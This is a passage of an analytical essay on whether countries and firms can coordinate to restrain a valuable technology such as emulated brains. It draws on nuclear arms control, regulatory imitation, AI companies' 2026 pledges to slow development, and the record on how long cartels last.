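In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and nine countries have nuclear weapons now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

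The NPT treats its members unequally. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

The difference between Kennedy's forecast and the result doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because forecasters at the time focused heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and many that could may never have wanted one badly. A bomb is expensive, and it may frighten a neighbour into building its own.

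Comparing members with non-members is no more reliable. Five countries are now outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Four of them have nuclear weapons, while none of the roughly 185 members that promised not to build them does. But India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building them, so membership may reflect what countries already intended rather than any effect of the treaty. Downs and colleagues illustrate this problem with an orchestra that makes few mistakes because it picks easy music.

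In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for which countries chose to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after joining. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes their two explanations. Inspections give countries information about one another, which makes cheating riskier and reassures neighbours, and the treaty also works through politics within each country. The article also notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

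Other researchers are less sure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen statistical studies have reached a variety of results, and asks whether data can settle the question. There are few nuclear programmes to study, and there are now almost no countries outside the treaty to compare with members. Studies that correct for what governments wanted also have to infer it from visible signs, such as alliances or past behaviour, which may not match a government's private intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is reasonable evidence that the treaty helped, but it can't establish by how much.

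### Restraint that great powers imposed

It is also hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of the superpowers, which were pressing countries both to join it and not to build bombs. The superpowers were enemies, but neither wanted twenty more nuclear powers. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

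South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a nuclear bomb in the 1970s, but backed down when the United States, which they relied on for protection, threatened to reduce its support. Taiwan later tried again, and American pressure ended its programme for good in 1988. Argentina and Brazil reached a more equal agreement. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Forecasters can learn more from Argentina and Brazil about whether rivals can restrain themselves, and more from Taiwan about whether strong states can restrain weak ones.

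Coercion of this kind can be a form of global coordination. A few great powers can agree to hold everyone else back without the consent of 190 governments. But they may exempt themselves. While the superpowers were discouraging other countries from building a first bomb, they built tens of thousands, and the world total reached about 70,000 in 1986. Great powers might likewise stop small countries from copying ems while letting their own firms copy as many as they liked. Em wages would then fall even though small holdouts were no threat.

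Coercion has also failed against fairly weak countries. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, nearly four years after announcing that it would leave the NPT. The United States did not attack, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Pakistan made much of its progress towards a bomb in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In both cases, the countries that might have applied enough pressure cared more about other aims.

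Iran is the current test of arms control. Under a 2015 deal, it accepted close monitoring of its civilian nuclear plants but much less access to its military bases, where inspections might have revealed targets for bombing. The United States left the deal in 2018. It and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and attacked the country again in 2026. Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the Security Council that September, for the first time in twenty years, but the committee responsible for sanctions was deadlocked. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives Tehran's position that outside attacks had disrupted the monitoring. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible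 shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in the country's ruling circles. Bombing can delay a nuclear programme, but it also gives the country attacked new reasons to want a weapon and to keep inspectors out.

These cases weaken Hanson's claim that places allowing ems would eventually win, because great powers have used force to stop countries from getting weapons they did not yet have. In Iraq, they did so after the weapons were already gone. The cases also suggest that the powers would have to agree quickly. The holdout in the earlier example overtook the rest of the world in under eight months, and nearly four years of pressure did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb.

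### Limits that have lapsed

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026. New START, signed in 2010, had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that the two governments extended it for five years in 2021, without conditions. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after invading Ukraine. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect air bases that Ukraine had just attacked. His complaint is another example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, though the war had damaged relations in many other ways.

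*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had proposed keeping the old limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has little reason to join such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Equal cuts would leave China far behind, and equal totals would require the other two to give up most of their warheads. Japan's navy had a similar grievance about its smaller share of battleships.

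The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards arms limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Donald Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons in return for a halt, and called this "a hard thing" for him to do.

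The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines has lost members too. More than 160 countries had joined it and destroyed over 55 million mines, though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries that border Russia decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which the treaty did not allow to leave during the war, announced that it was suspending its obligations. Most members have stayed, but few of them expect Russia to invade.

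Governments have found it even harder to limit weapons that they are still developing. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The talks are held under a weapons convention with 128 members, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any one of them can block a decision. The supporters could write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would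 probably not join.

### What each side can take from the record

| Agreement | In force | Who stayed outside | Known cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | 1923–1936 | No leading naval power | Some oversized ships |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea left | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | A few states | A huge Soviet programme |
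| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Four states | Syria kept and used weapons; evidence of a secret Russian programme |
| New START | 2011–2026 | China and all other nuclear states | Russia stopped allowing inspections |
| Landmine ban | Since 1999 | Most of the largest military powers | Few cases by members; five members left |

Someone who assumes competition by default can point out that the great powers gave up entire classes of weapon mainly when they had little use for them, but accepted only ceilings on battleships and long-range nuclear missiles. The naval ceilings lasted about thirteen years and New START's lasted fifteen. The Soviet Union ignored the germ weapons ban when it thought the weapons were worth having. Most of these treaties also let members leave at short notice. An economy that doubled every month would grow eightfold during the NPT's three-month notice period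 and 64-fold during the landmine ban's six-month period.

Nuclear restraint is a very strong case for expecting coordination. Few things make a state as powerful as nuclear weapons do, yet more than 180 countries live without them, including several, such as Japan and Germany, that could surely build them. The handful of countries that did not hold back failed to set off a general rush, which would be hard to explain if a single defector always forced the others to follow. But this restraint required superpowers that agreed on this one issue and protected many of the countries that held back, so it is better evidence for coordination among a few strong states than for a pact among equals.

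How far the case applies to ems depends partly on money. A country without nuclear weapons saves the cost of building them and its firms lose very little, whereas a country without ems would forgo new profits every day. Coe and Vaynman mention a closer parallel. Between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have needed to tell an army truck from a delivery van, but every economy would have had to do without motor vehicles.

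## How countries adopt the same restrictions without a treaty

Since the interwar years, when no great power would give up motor vehicles, governments have held back other useful civilian technologies without signing a treaty. Hanson described this himself in *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on Overcoming Bias. He had been reading J. Storrs Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which blames American attitudes and regulation for holding back nuclear power and private aircraft. Hanson asked how one country's rules could stop a technology when dozens of other countries could pursue it. If countries compete, one country's refusal should make the others more eager to go ahead.

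Hanson uses the same reasoning when he predicts that a few places will leave ems (emulated human brains) largely unregulated. With nuclear power, however, he found that nearly every country had made the same choice. He allowed that the great powers might have pressed others to limit it because it is close to nuclear weapons, but he saw similar conformity in other fields. By his account, most countries copied American rules for aircraft and the American system of state control over radio frequencies. China followed the consensus against human cloning, although some people had expected it not to. Almost every country blocked public prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In early 2020, health authorities around the world suddenly replaced their usual approach to epidemics with lockdowns and masks.

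### Why regulators follow one another

Hanson thinks elites around the world talk to one another and form a consensus that officials feel pressure to follow. A regulator whose policy fails gets far more blame if other countries chose differently. Experts take part, but elites often overrule them or listen only to the dissenters they prefer. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, then all go along because anyone who refused would lose status. No one directs the process, though some people have much more influence than others.

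A small model shows how fear of blame can affect regulators' decisions. Suppose five regulators are each deciding whether to allow a technology that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A regulator who allows it earns some credit if there is no disaster. If there is one, the regulator receives 100 units of blame, minus 20 for each country that had already allowed the technology. Allowing it is worthwhile if 0.9 × credit is more than 0.1 × blame, so the credit must exceed a ninth of the blame. The regulators differ in how much credit they would earn.

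| Countries already allowing it | Blame for a disaster | Credit needed | Next regulator's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 80 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 6.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.2 | 4 |

The first regulator goes ahead, which reduces the blame enough for the second to follow, and eventually all five allow the technology. If the first regulator's credit were 11 instead of 12, none of them would allow it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chain reactions like this in 1978, using riots as an example. Such chain reactions could explain Hanson's observation that policy now varies far more over time than between countries, since a small change in one country can change policy in all the others.

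One reader of the post suggested instead that rules naturally converge on best practice. Another thought that disasters drive regulation, because grieving relatives and their lawyers demand action. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 is consistent with both of these explanations and with Hanson's. China grounded the aircraft the day after its second fatal crash, most of the world followed, and the United States was among the last, two days after China. Regulators had real evidence of danger, but each also had less need to justify a grounding once others had acted. Aviation is a weak example of conformity without a treaty, because aircraft have to land abroad and a 1944 convention provides for common standards.

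### Countries that went their own way

Hanson's account of radio is doubtful too. He says other countries copied the United States after Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, wrecked an early system of property rights in frequencies in the 1920s. But Britain had required a government licence for wireless transmitters since 1904. Governments may have adopted similar rules because they all wanted control of a powerful medium.

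The evidence from the pandemic is stronger. Early in March 2020, thirteen countries had closed all their schools. By mid-April, closures affected more than nine in ten of the world's pupils. Some similarity would have occurred without copying, because the virus reached every country at about the same time, but Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found that other governments' earlier decisions strongly influenced governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More democratic countries were slower to act but more influenced by other countries' examples.

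Sweden was the best-known exception. It kept shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open, and its officials did not recommend masks to the public until the end of 2020. Sweden had many more deaths than its Nordic neighbours that year, though its excess mortality over 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Its officials faced foreign criticism, as Hanson's theory would predict, and gradually moved closer to their neighbours' policies, setting tight limits on gatherings in November 2020. Hanson also wrote that countries everywhere had rejected cheap, fast tests, but Slovakia used them to test about two-thirds of its population over one weekend in the autumn of 2020. The pressure to conform was strong, but it did not stop every government that wanted to try something else.

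Countries differ more on nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built more than fifty reactors in about 25 years and eventually got around three-quarters of its electricity from them. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China has built more than fifty since 2000. France later followed the wider trend towards building fewer reactors, and since the 1990s it has started and finished only one at home. Its earlier lead did not make it so much richer than Germany that other countries had to copy it.

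Rules on genetically modified crops also differ by region. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow them on a huge scale, while those in the European Union grow only one, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that the crops raised farmers' profits by 68% on average. Europe could afford to forgo these profits because farming is a small part of its economy and governments subsidise it heavily. European farmers also feed their animals imported modified soya.

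America has loosened its restrictions on prediction markets since Hanson wrote. In 2024 an American court allowed the company Kalshi to offer bets on elections, and by late 2025 Americans were trading billions of dollars of contracts a month, mostly on sport. Regulators in France and Singapore acted to keep their residents off Polymarket, a rival platform. A worldwide restriction therefore broke down in its largest market within a few years, although not every other country followed. Hanson also chose examples in which countries agree. They agree less on paid surrogacy, which France and Germany ban and California allows, so some European couples travel to California to have children.

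### What the research on policy diffusion adds

Political scientists call the spread of policies between countries policy diffusion. In 2006, Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett distinguished four causes: coercion by a powerful country, competition for trade and investment, learning from other countries' results, and imitation of respected countries. Hanson's account is mostly about imitation, which he attributes to fear of blame.

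His emphasis on elites may be too narrow. The legal scholar Katerina Linos found in survey experiments that Americans were more willing to support health and family policies when they heard that other rich countries had them. If ordinary voters care about foreign examples, a politician may copy another country's ban to win an election, even if elites haven't discussed it.

Competition can make rules looser. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s, partly because governments wanted to attract companies. Competition can also make rules stricter when a large market has strict ones, as when foreign firms follow European rules on chemicals or personal data to sell in Europe. The outcome depends on whether firms gain more from moving to a permissive country or from keeping access to a strict one. Since ems could work from almost anywhere,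 competition would probably loosen the rules for them.

Countries that copy a rule may not enforce it. In 1997 the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues argued that states imitate a shared picture of what a modern state should do, a view close to Hanson's. They added that many states adopt the approved policies on paper but act differently. Researchers who only count laws could therefore find a complete worldwide ban on copying ems while owners in several countries went on copying them.

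### Technologies left unused

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not fall directly on them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses three cases that the group has studied in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The project includes actors who hesitated as well as those who refused, so a technology can count even if some people used it.

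Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argues in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that slowing down AI is more feasible than many researchers assume. Her own list of technologies that have been held back includes human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. In his notes on the essay, the software designer Andy Matuschak highlights her point that people who hope to build something like a god can be strangely unambitious when they consider slowing down.

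To test the default assumption that countries will compete, a case must be one where a country could gain a lot by defecting, yet almost every country holds back. Few of the cases meet both conditions.

| Technology | Gain to a defector | How widely people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Many countries, but not France or China |
| Genetically modified crops | Large for some farmers, small for a whole economy | Most of Europe and some other countries |
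| Cloning a person | Small | Everywhere, as far as anyone knows |
| Geoengineering | Possibly huge, but shared with the world | Almost everywhere so far |
| Challenge trials for COVID vaccines | Possibly large | Everywhere in 2020; Britain ran one in 2021 |
| Strep A vaccines | Many lives, but modest sales | US rules blocked trials for decades; no country has a licensed vaccine |

Geoengineering, such as spraying particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, looks like the best example of worldwide restraint. Many states could afford to spray, but none has done so on a large scale. Harvard researchers cancelled even a small outdoor experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the forgone value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But most of that value lies in the future,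 and a country that sprayed would share the benefit with everybody else while taking most of the blame. It therefore has much less reason to act alone than an owner would have for copying a profitable worker.

In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose to see whether a vaccine works, which can be quicker than waiting for people to catch the disease. A country that proved a COVID vaccine even a month earlier might have saved thousands of lives and a lot of money, but no country ran a COVID challenge trial in 2020. The first began in Britain in March 2021, after vaccination had started, and it studied how infection develops rather than whether a vaccine works. Russia and China moved faster by approving or giving out vaccines before large trials had finished. They broke a related rule when the reward was high, but both still avoided infecting volunteers.

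Cloning is the closest parallel to ems in subject, since both involve copying people. Dozens of countries ban it, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating babies from edited embryos, even though his work promised national prestige. But a clone of a brilliant lawyer starts as a baby who needs twenty years of upbringing and may not want to study law, while a copied em could start work the same day with everything the original knew. The cloning bans show that people in almost every culture can find copying humans repugnant, but no country has had to give up much by banning it.

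### When breaking ranks pays more

In the model above, a regulator who could earn 11 in credit by deviating still conformed. One who could make the country's output double every month would presumably earn far more, and so have a stronger reason to deviate. Conformity among officials also gives little protection against a ruler who doesn't care what elites elsewhere think. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite pressure much stronger than bad publicity.

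Conformity makes a worldwide limit far more likely than it would be if each country decided alone. Suppose there are 100 countries and a 30% chance that world opinion settles on a limit. If it does, each country follows with probability 99%. The chance that all 100 follow is then 0.3 × 0.99^100, or about 11%. If each country instead decided alone, with a 30% chance of choosing a limit, the chance that all 100 chose one would be practically zero. But the result is very sensitive to how reliably countries follow world opinion. If the profits from ems reduced the 99% to 95%, the 11% would fall to about 0.2%.

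World opinion might also settle on allowing ems. In a note added to the post, Hanson credits John Nye with the point that only a few countries can pursue a new technology in its early years, and that their rules become a standard that later regulators are reluctant to defy. Other countries might therefore follow the first country with ems, whether it restricted copying or allowed it without limit, for fear of standing out.

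Countries can copy each other's restrictions faster than they can negotiate a treaty, which takes years. The school closures of 2020 spread across most of the world in about six weeks. In that time, the holdout in the earlier example would reach less than 2% of world output. Opinion could therefore shift quickly enough for other countries to isolate it, if people noticed the danger early and agreed on what it was. That may be harder than it was in 2020, when every government could see hospitals filling up abroad, because the early months of an em economy might look like a small country getting rich.

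Hanson expects this kind of conformity to weaken. He believes that people have returned to some forager attitudes over the last few centuries as they have come to feel rich and safe, and that this change sped up in the decades after the Second World War. He sees world elites gossiping their way to a consensus as part of that return. He writes that forager values seem likely to decline in an Age of Em, because poor people under pressure would be less likely to keep them. He would welcome more variety, because he thinks governments now try far too few policies.

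This expectation doesn't settle whether the Age of Em begins with free copying, because humans would first decide whether to allow it. They would probably be richer than people today and have the attitudes that Hanson says produce conformity. If they agreed on a strict limit and enforced it, ems might never become poor enough to change those attitudes.

### AI companies in 2026

AI companies currently have a strong financial incentive to go ahead with AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

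In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check how far it set Anthropic back. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post quoting the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between models.

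In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. The project estimates that doing this throughout a rapid takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

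Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices voluntarily. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. This resembles Hanson's mechanism, with lost recruits in place of blame. The threat of losing recruits seems most likely to spread practices that companies would rather adopt than lose good staff. A long delay seems less likely to be one of them, because it could make a company fall behind in the race.

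The voluntary accord that President Trump and six American companies signed at the White House in September also calls for fairly undemanding measures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require slowing progress for many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

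## How long private cartels last

Firms sometimes form cartels without a government asking them to, because restraint raises every member's profits. An AI company that slows down, by contrast, mostly helps other people. Cartels are therefore a fairly favourable test of whether rivals can stop competing when nobody enforces the deal. They also resemble the agreement that Hanson's clans would need to keep em wages from falling.

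*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared studies of how long cartels last. In a wide range of these studies, half the cartels survived for at least five or six years. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) added data on 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Many economists had expected cartels to fail quickly. George Stigler argued in 1964 that members would secretly cut their prices until the agreement collapsed.

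| Cartels | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–1939 | 71 | 3.7, or 8.3 counting those that the Second World War cut short |
| American export associations, 1918–1965 | 125 | 5.3 |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 |
| American prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 |
| International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |

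The lifespans of individual cartels vary far more than these averages do. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, fixed prices only from January to November 1990, because one large firm would not go along. Swedish brewers ran a cartel for fifty years, and three shipping cartels each lasted at least that long. About a tenth of the 81 recent cartels lasted two years or less, and a third of those that lasted more than five years lasted more than ten.

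Many cartels also re-form. Copper producers formed five cartels between 1888 and 1968. Together, these operated for 35 of the 99 years from the start of the first to the end of the last. Members may learn from failure. Swedish brewers formed their long cartel after years of unsuccessful talks and a weaker agreement, and they had the support of a stronger trade association.

### Newcomers and quarrels

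Secret cheating seems to be a smaller problem than Stigler thought. Levenstein and Suslow studied 19 industries that had formed 50 cartels. New competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, and failed bargaining ended about a quarter. War and legal action accounted for another quarter, and cheating for less than a tenth. In other samples, cheating and disagreement account for between 24% and 59% of failures, but these figures include open quarrels about market shares as well as secret price cuts.

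New competitors can destroy a cartel even when all its members keep to the agreement. Chinese firms made 3% of the world's vitamin B6 in 1991 and 48% by 1993, and the cartel's members soon gave up. American salt producers tried many ways of fixing prices in the nineteenth century, but each arrangement collapsed within a year or two because others could too easily start making salt.

Successful cartels work hard to prevent cheating. Members of the citric acid cartel exchanged sales figures every month, and a firm that had sold more than its share had to buy acid from one that had sold less. About a third of the 81 recent cartels had compensation rules of this kind, and they were significantly less likely to break up. Only 19% punished a member, and those cartels were more likely to fail. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". Punishment may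 be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, but the finding fits poorly with the idea that occasional price wars keep members in line.

The number of members matters less than one might expect from the theory that larger cartels are harder to sustain. In one American sample, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them, and prosecutors may have missed small groups that could collude without leaving records. A thousand clans would still be an unusually large cartel, but several hundred American brewers sustained one for nine years during and after the Depression.

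### How much cartels raise prices

A cartel can last for decades and achieve little. The economist John Connor has collected estimates of overcharges, the percentage by which a cartel raised its price above what buyers would otherwise have paid. Padilla, Andreu and colleagues report in *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* that the 2024 edition of his collection covers 709 cartels, with a median overcharge of 25% overall and 21% for 2000 to 2019.

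Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, criticise the use of such figures. In an earlier version of the data, with 1,119 cartel episodes, the median was 23% but the mean was 45.5%, because a few estimates were very large, the largest being 1,800%. The estimates also came from different methods, some of which attributed every price change during the cartel's operation to the cartel. After correcting for these problems, they put both the mean and the median at about 16%. However, they fitted the correction only to estimates of 49% or less, which probably lowered the result.

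Padilla and colleagues report that other corrections give median overcharges of 16 to 18%, and that 23% of the cartels in one cleaned version of the data overcharged by less than 10%. They have a stake in the question, since they appear as expert witnesses in cartel cases and argue that courts should take small estimates seriously. But their figures are close to those of Boyer and Kotchoni, and even Connor's median is modest.

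An overcharge of 16 to 25% would raise the em wage from a competitive 2 to between 2.32 and 2.50. A single family that controlled all the copies in its trade would choose a wage of 6.50. In one older sample, 19 of 51 cartels came closer to that result, raising their price to at least three times the cost of production and distribution, which would mean an em wage of 6. But with a typical cartel's overcharge, Hanson's prediction of near-subsistence wages would still be roughly right.

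### The cartels that nobody caught

Most of what economists know about modern cartels comes from those that authorities discovered. Some scholars think these cartels have shorter lives than the rest because discovery ends them, while others think they have longer lives because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that either could be right. In their model, a cartel has some chance each year of collapsing and some chance of being discovered. If these chances are the same for all cartels, the caught ones are a fair sample. Discovery ends them early, but authorities catch the same fraction of cartels at every age, so caught cartels last as long, on average, as all cartels.

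The bias appears when cartels differ. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds, and that authorities are as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other year.

| How the two kinds differ | Average life of all cartels | Average life of caught cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse is 5% or 30%; chance of discovery is 10% for both | 4.8 years | 5.7 years |
| Yearly chance of discovery is 5% or 30%; chance of collapse is 10% for both | 4.8 years | 4.0 years |

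In the first row, fragile cartels often end before anyone finds them, so detected cartels last longer on average than cartels in general. The second row has the opposite bias, because careless cartels end early and make up much of the sample.

Harrington and Wei fitted the model to 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They concluded that this figure could be up to 10% too high or 15% too low, which puts the true average between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. They estimated that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both.

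The range is narrow, but it depends on the mathematical form assumed for the differences between cartels and on the recorded starting dates being accurate. Prosecutors can often prove only the later part of a conspiracy, so real lifetimes are probably somewhat longer. The durations also can't be used to estimate how many cartels escape discovery, because the same data would fit a world in which authorities catch almost all of them or almost none.

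### How far the law shortens their lives

Almost 80% of the 81 recent cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened. Their lifetimes therefore partly reflect how well governments enforce competition law, and aren't simply evidence that collusion fails on its own.

Since 1993 the United States has offered automatic amnesty to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins, and the European Union has had a similar policy since 1996. Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels became significantly more likely to break up after 1995, when enforcement against international cartels increased. The law also deprives cartels of their best tool, a joint sales agency, which made it impossible for members to offer secret discounts. Seven of the 19 industries in the earlier case studies used one, but none of the 81 recent cartels did, because prosecutors could easily find such an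 agency.

Some cartels were already failing when prosecutors ended them. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to fixing the price of methionine, an animal feed additive, after its rival Monsanto had refused to join and made the cartel nearly useless. Rhône-Poulenc did not report another cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the world market. Shell reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had failed to agree on prices. In cases like these, a member that wanted to leave went to the authorities to protect itself.

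The law seems to be only part of the reason cartels end. Many international cartels between the world wars were legal in most of the countries where they operated, yet they did not last much longer than the ones prosecutors have broken up since 1990. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* gives five to eight years as the usual average duration for a century or more. The comparison between legal and prosecuted cartels is rough, because the cartels that form despite the risk of prison may be the most durable. The Japanese export cartels, which lasted longest on average, also had active support from their government.

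The law may have done more to limit what cartels charge. In Boyer and Kotchoni's data, the median overcharge is 29% for cartels before 1973 and 21% for later ones. Padilla and colleagues suggest that a cartel that fears discovery may settle for a smaller overcharge to keep its members from cheating, much as Barrett's large treaties last because they require little of their members.

### OPEC and the Saudi exception

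Prosecutors have never broken up the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five oil-producing states founded in 1960. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their samples because governments want stability and influence as well as profit. OPEC is still useful here because no higher authority can make its members keep their promises.

OPEC has outlived nearly every private cartel, but the political scientist Jeff Colgan doubts that it works as a cartel. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, he finds that it has little or no effect on how much oil its members produce. He reports in *OPEC, the phantom menace* (Good Authority) that members have exceeded their quotas 96% of the time since OPEC introduced them in 1982. Countries that joined did not slow their production, and changes in quotas did not lead to changes in output. In *OPEC at 60* (2020), he describes OPEC as a political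 club that gives its members prestige.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a reply for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi points out that members may set quotas expecting everyone to cheat a little. Suppose a country would produce 130 without an agreement, has a quota of 100 and produces 105. It has broken its quota but still cut output by 25. Levi gives more weight to the finding that quotas barely help to predict how production changes from month to month.

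He also notes that Colgan does not deny that Saudi Arabia alone can prop up the oil price. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017) estimate that OPEC's market power wasted $105 billion to $163 billion between 1970 and 2014, because the world pumped expensive oil while cheaper oil stayed in the ground. This waste would be hard to explain if every OPEC member had produced all it could, but it could have occurred even if the quotas didn't work.

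A large producer can gain by limiting its own output, even without an agreement. In the em example, suppose many small owners run 4,000 copies in total and can't add more. The largest owner could add 5,000, but the wage would fall to 2 and nobody would make a profit. It does best by adding only 2,500, which keeps the wage at 4.50. The small owners benefit without giving anything up. But if they later expand to 8,000 copies, the largest owner's best choice is only 500, and the wage falls to 2.50.

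Saudi Arabia faced this problem in the 1980s. High prices had encouraged drilling in places such as the North Sea and Alaska, and OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to under a third in 1985. To keep prices up, Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to under 4 million in 1985. It then abandoned this policy and pumped more, and the price of oil fell by about half within months.

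Since 2016 OPEC has also coordinated with Russia and other outside producers as OPEC+. They fell out in March 2020 and started a price war, then agreed the next month to cut output by almost 10 million barrels a day as the pandemic reduced demand. Qatar left OPEC in 2019, Ecuador in 2020, and Angola at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota. Belonging to OPEC has not reliably meant restraining output, so OPEC's survival is weak evidence of how much oil it keeps off the market.

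### A century of diamonds

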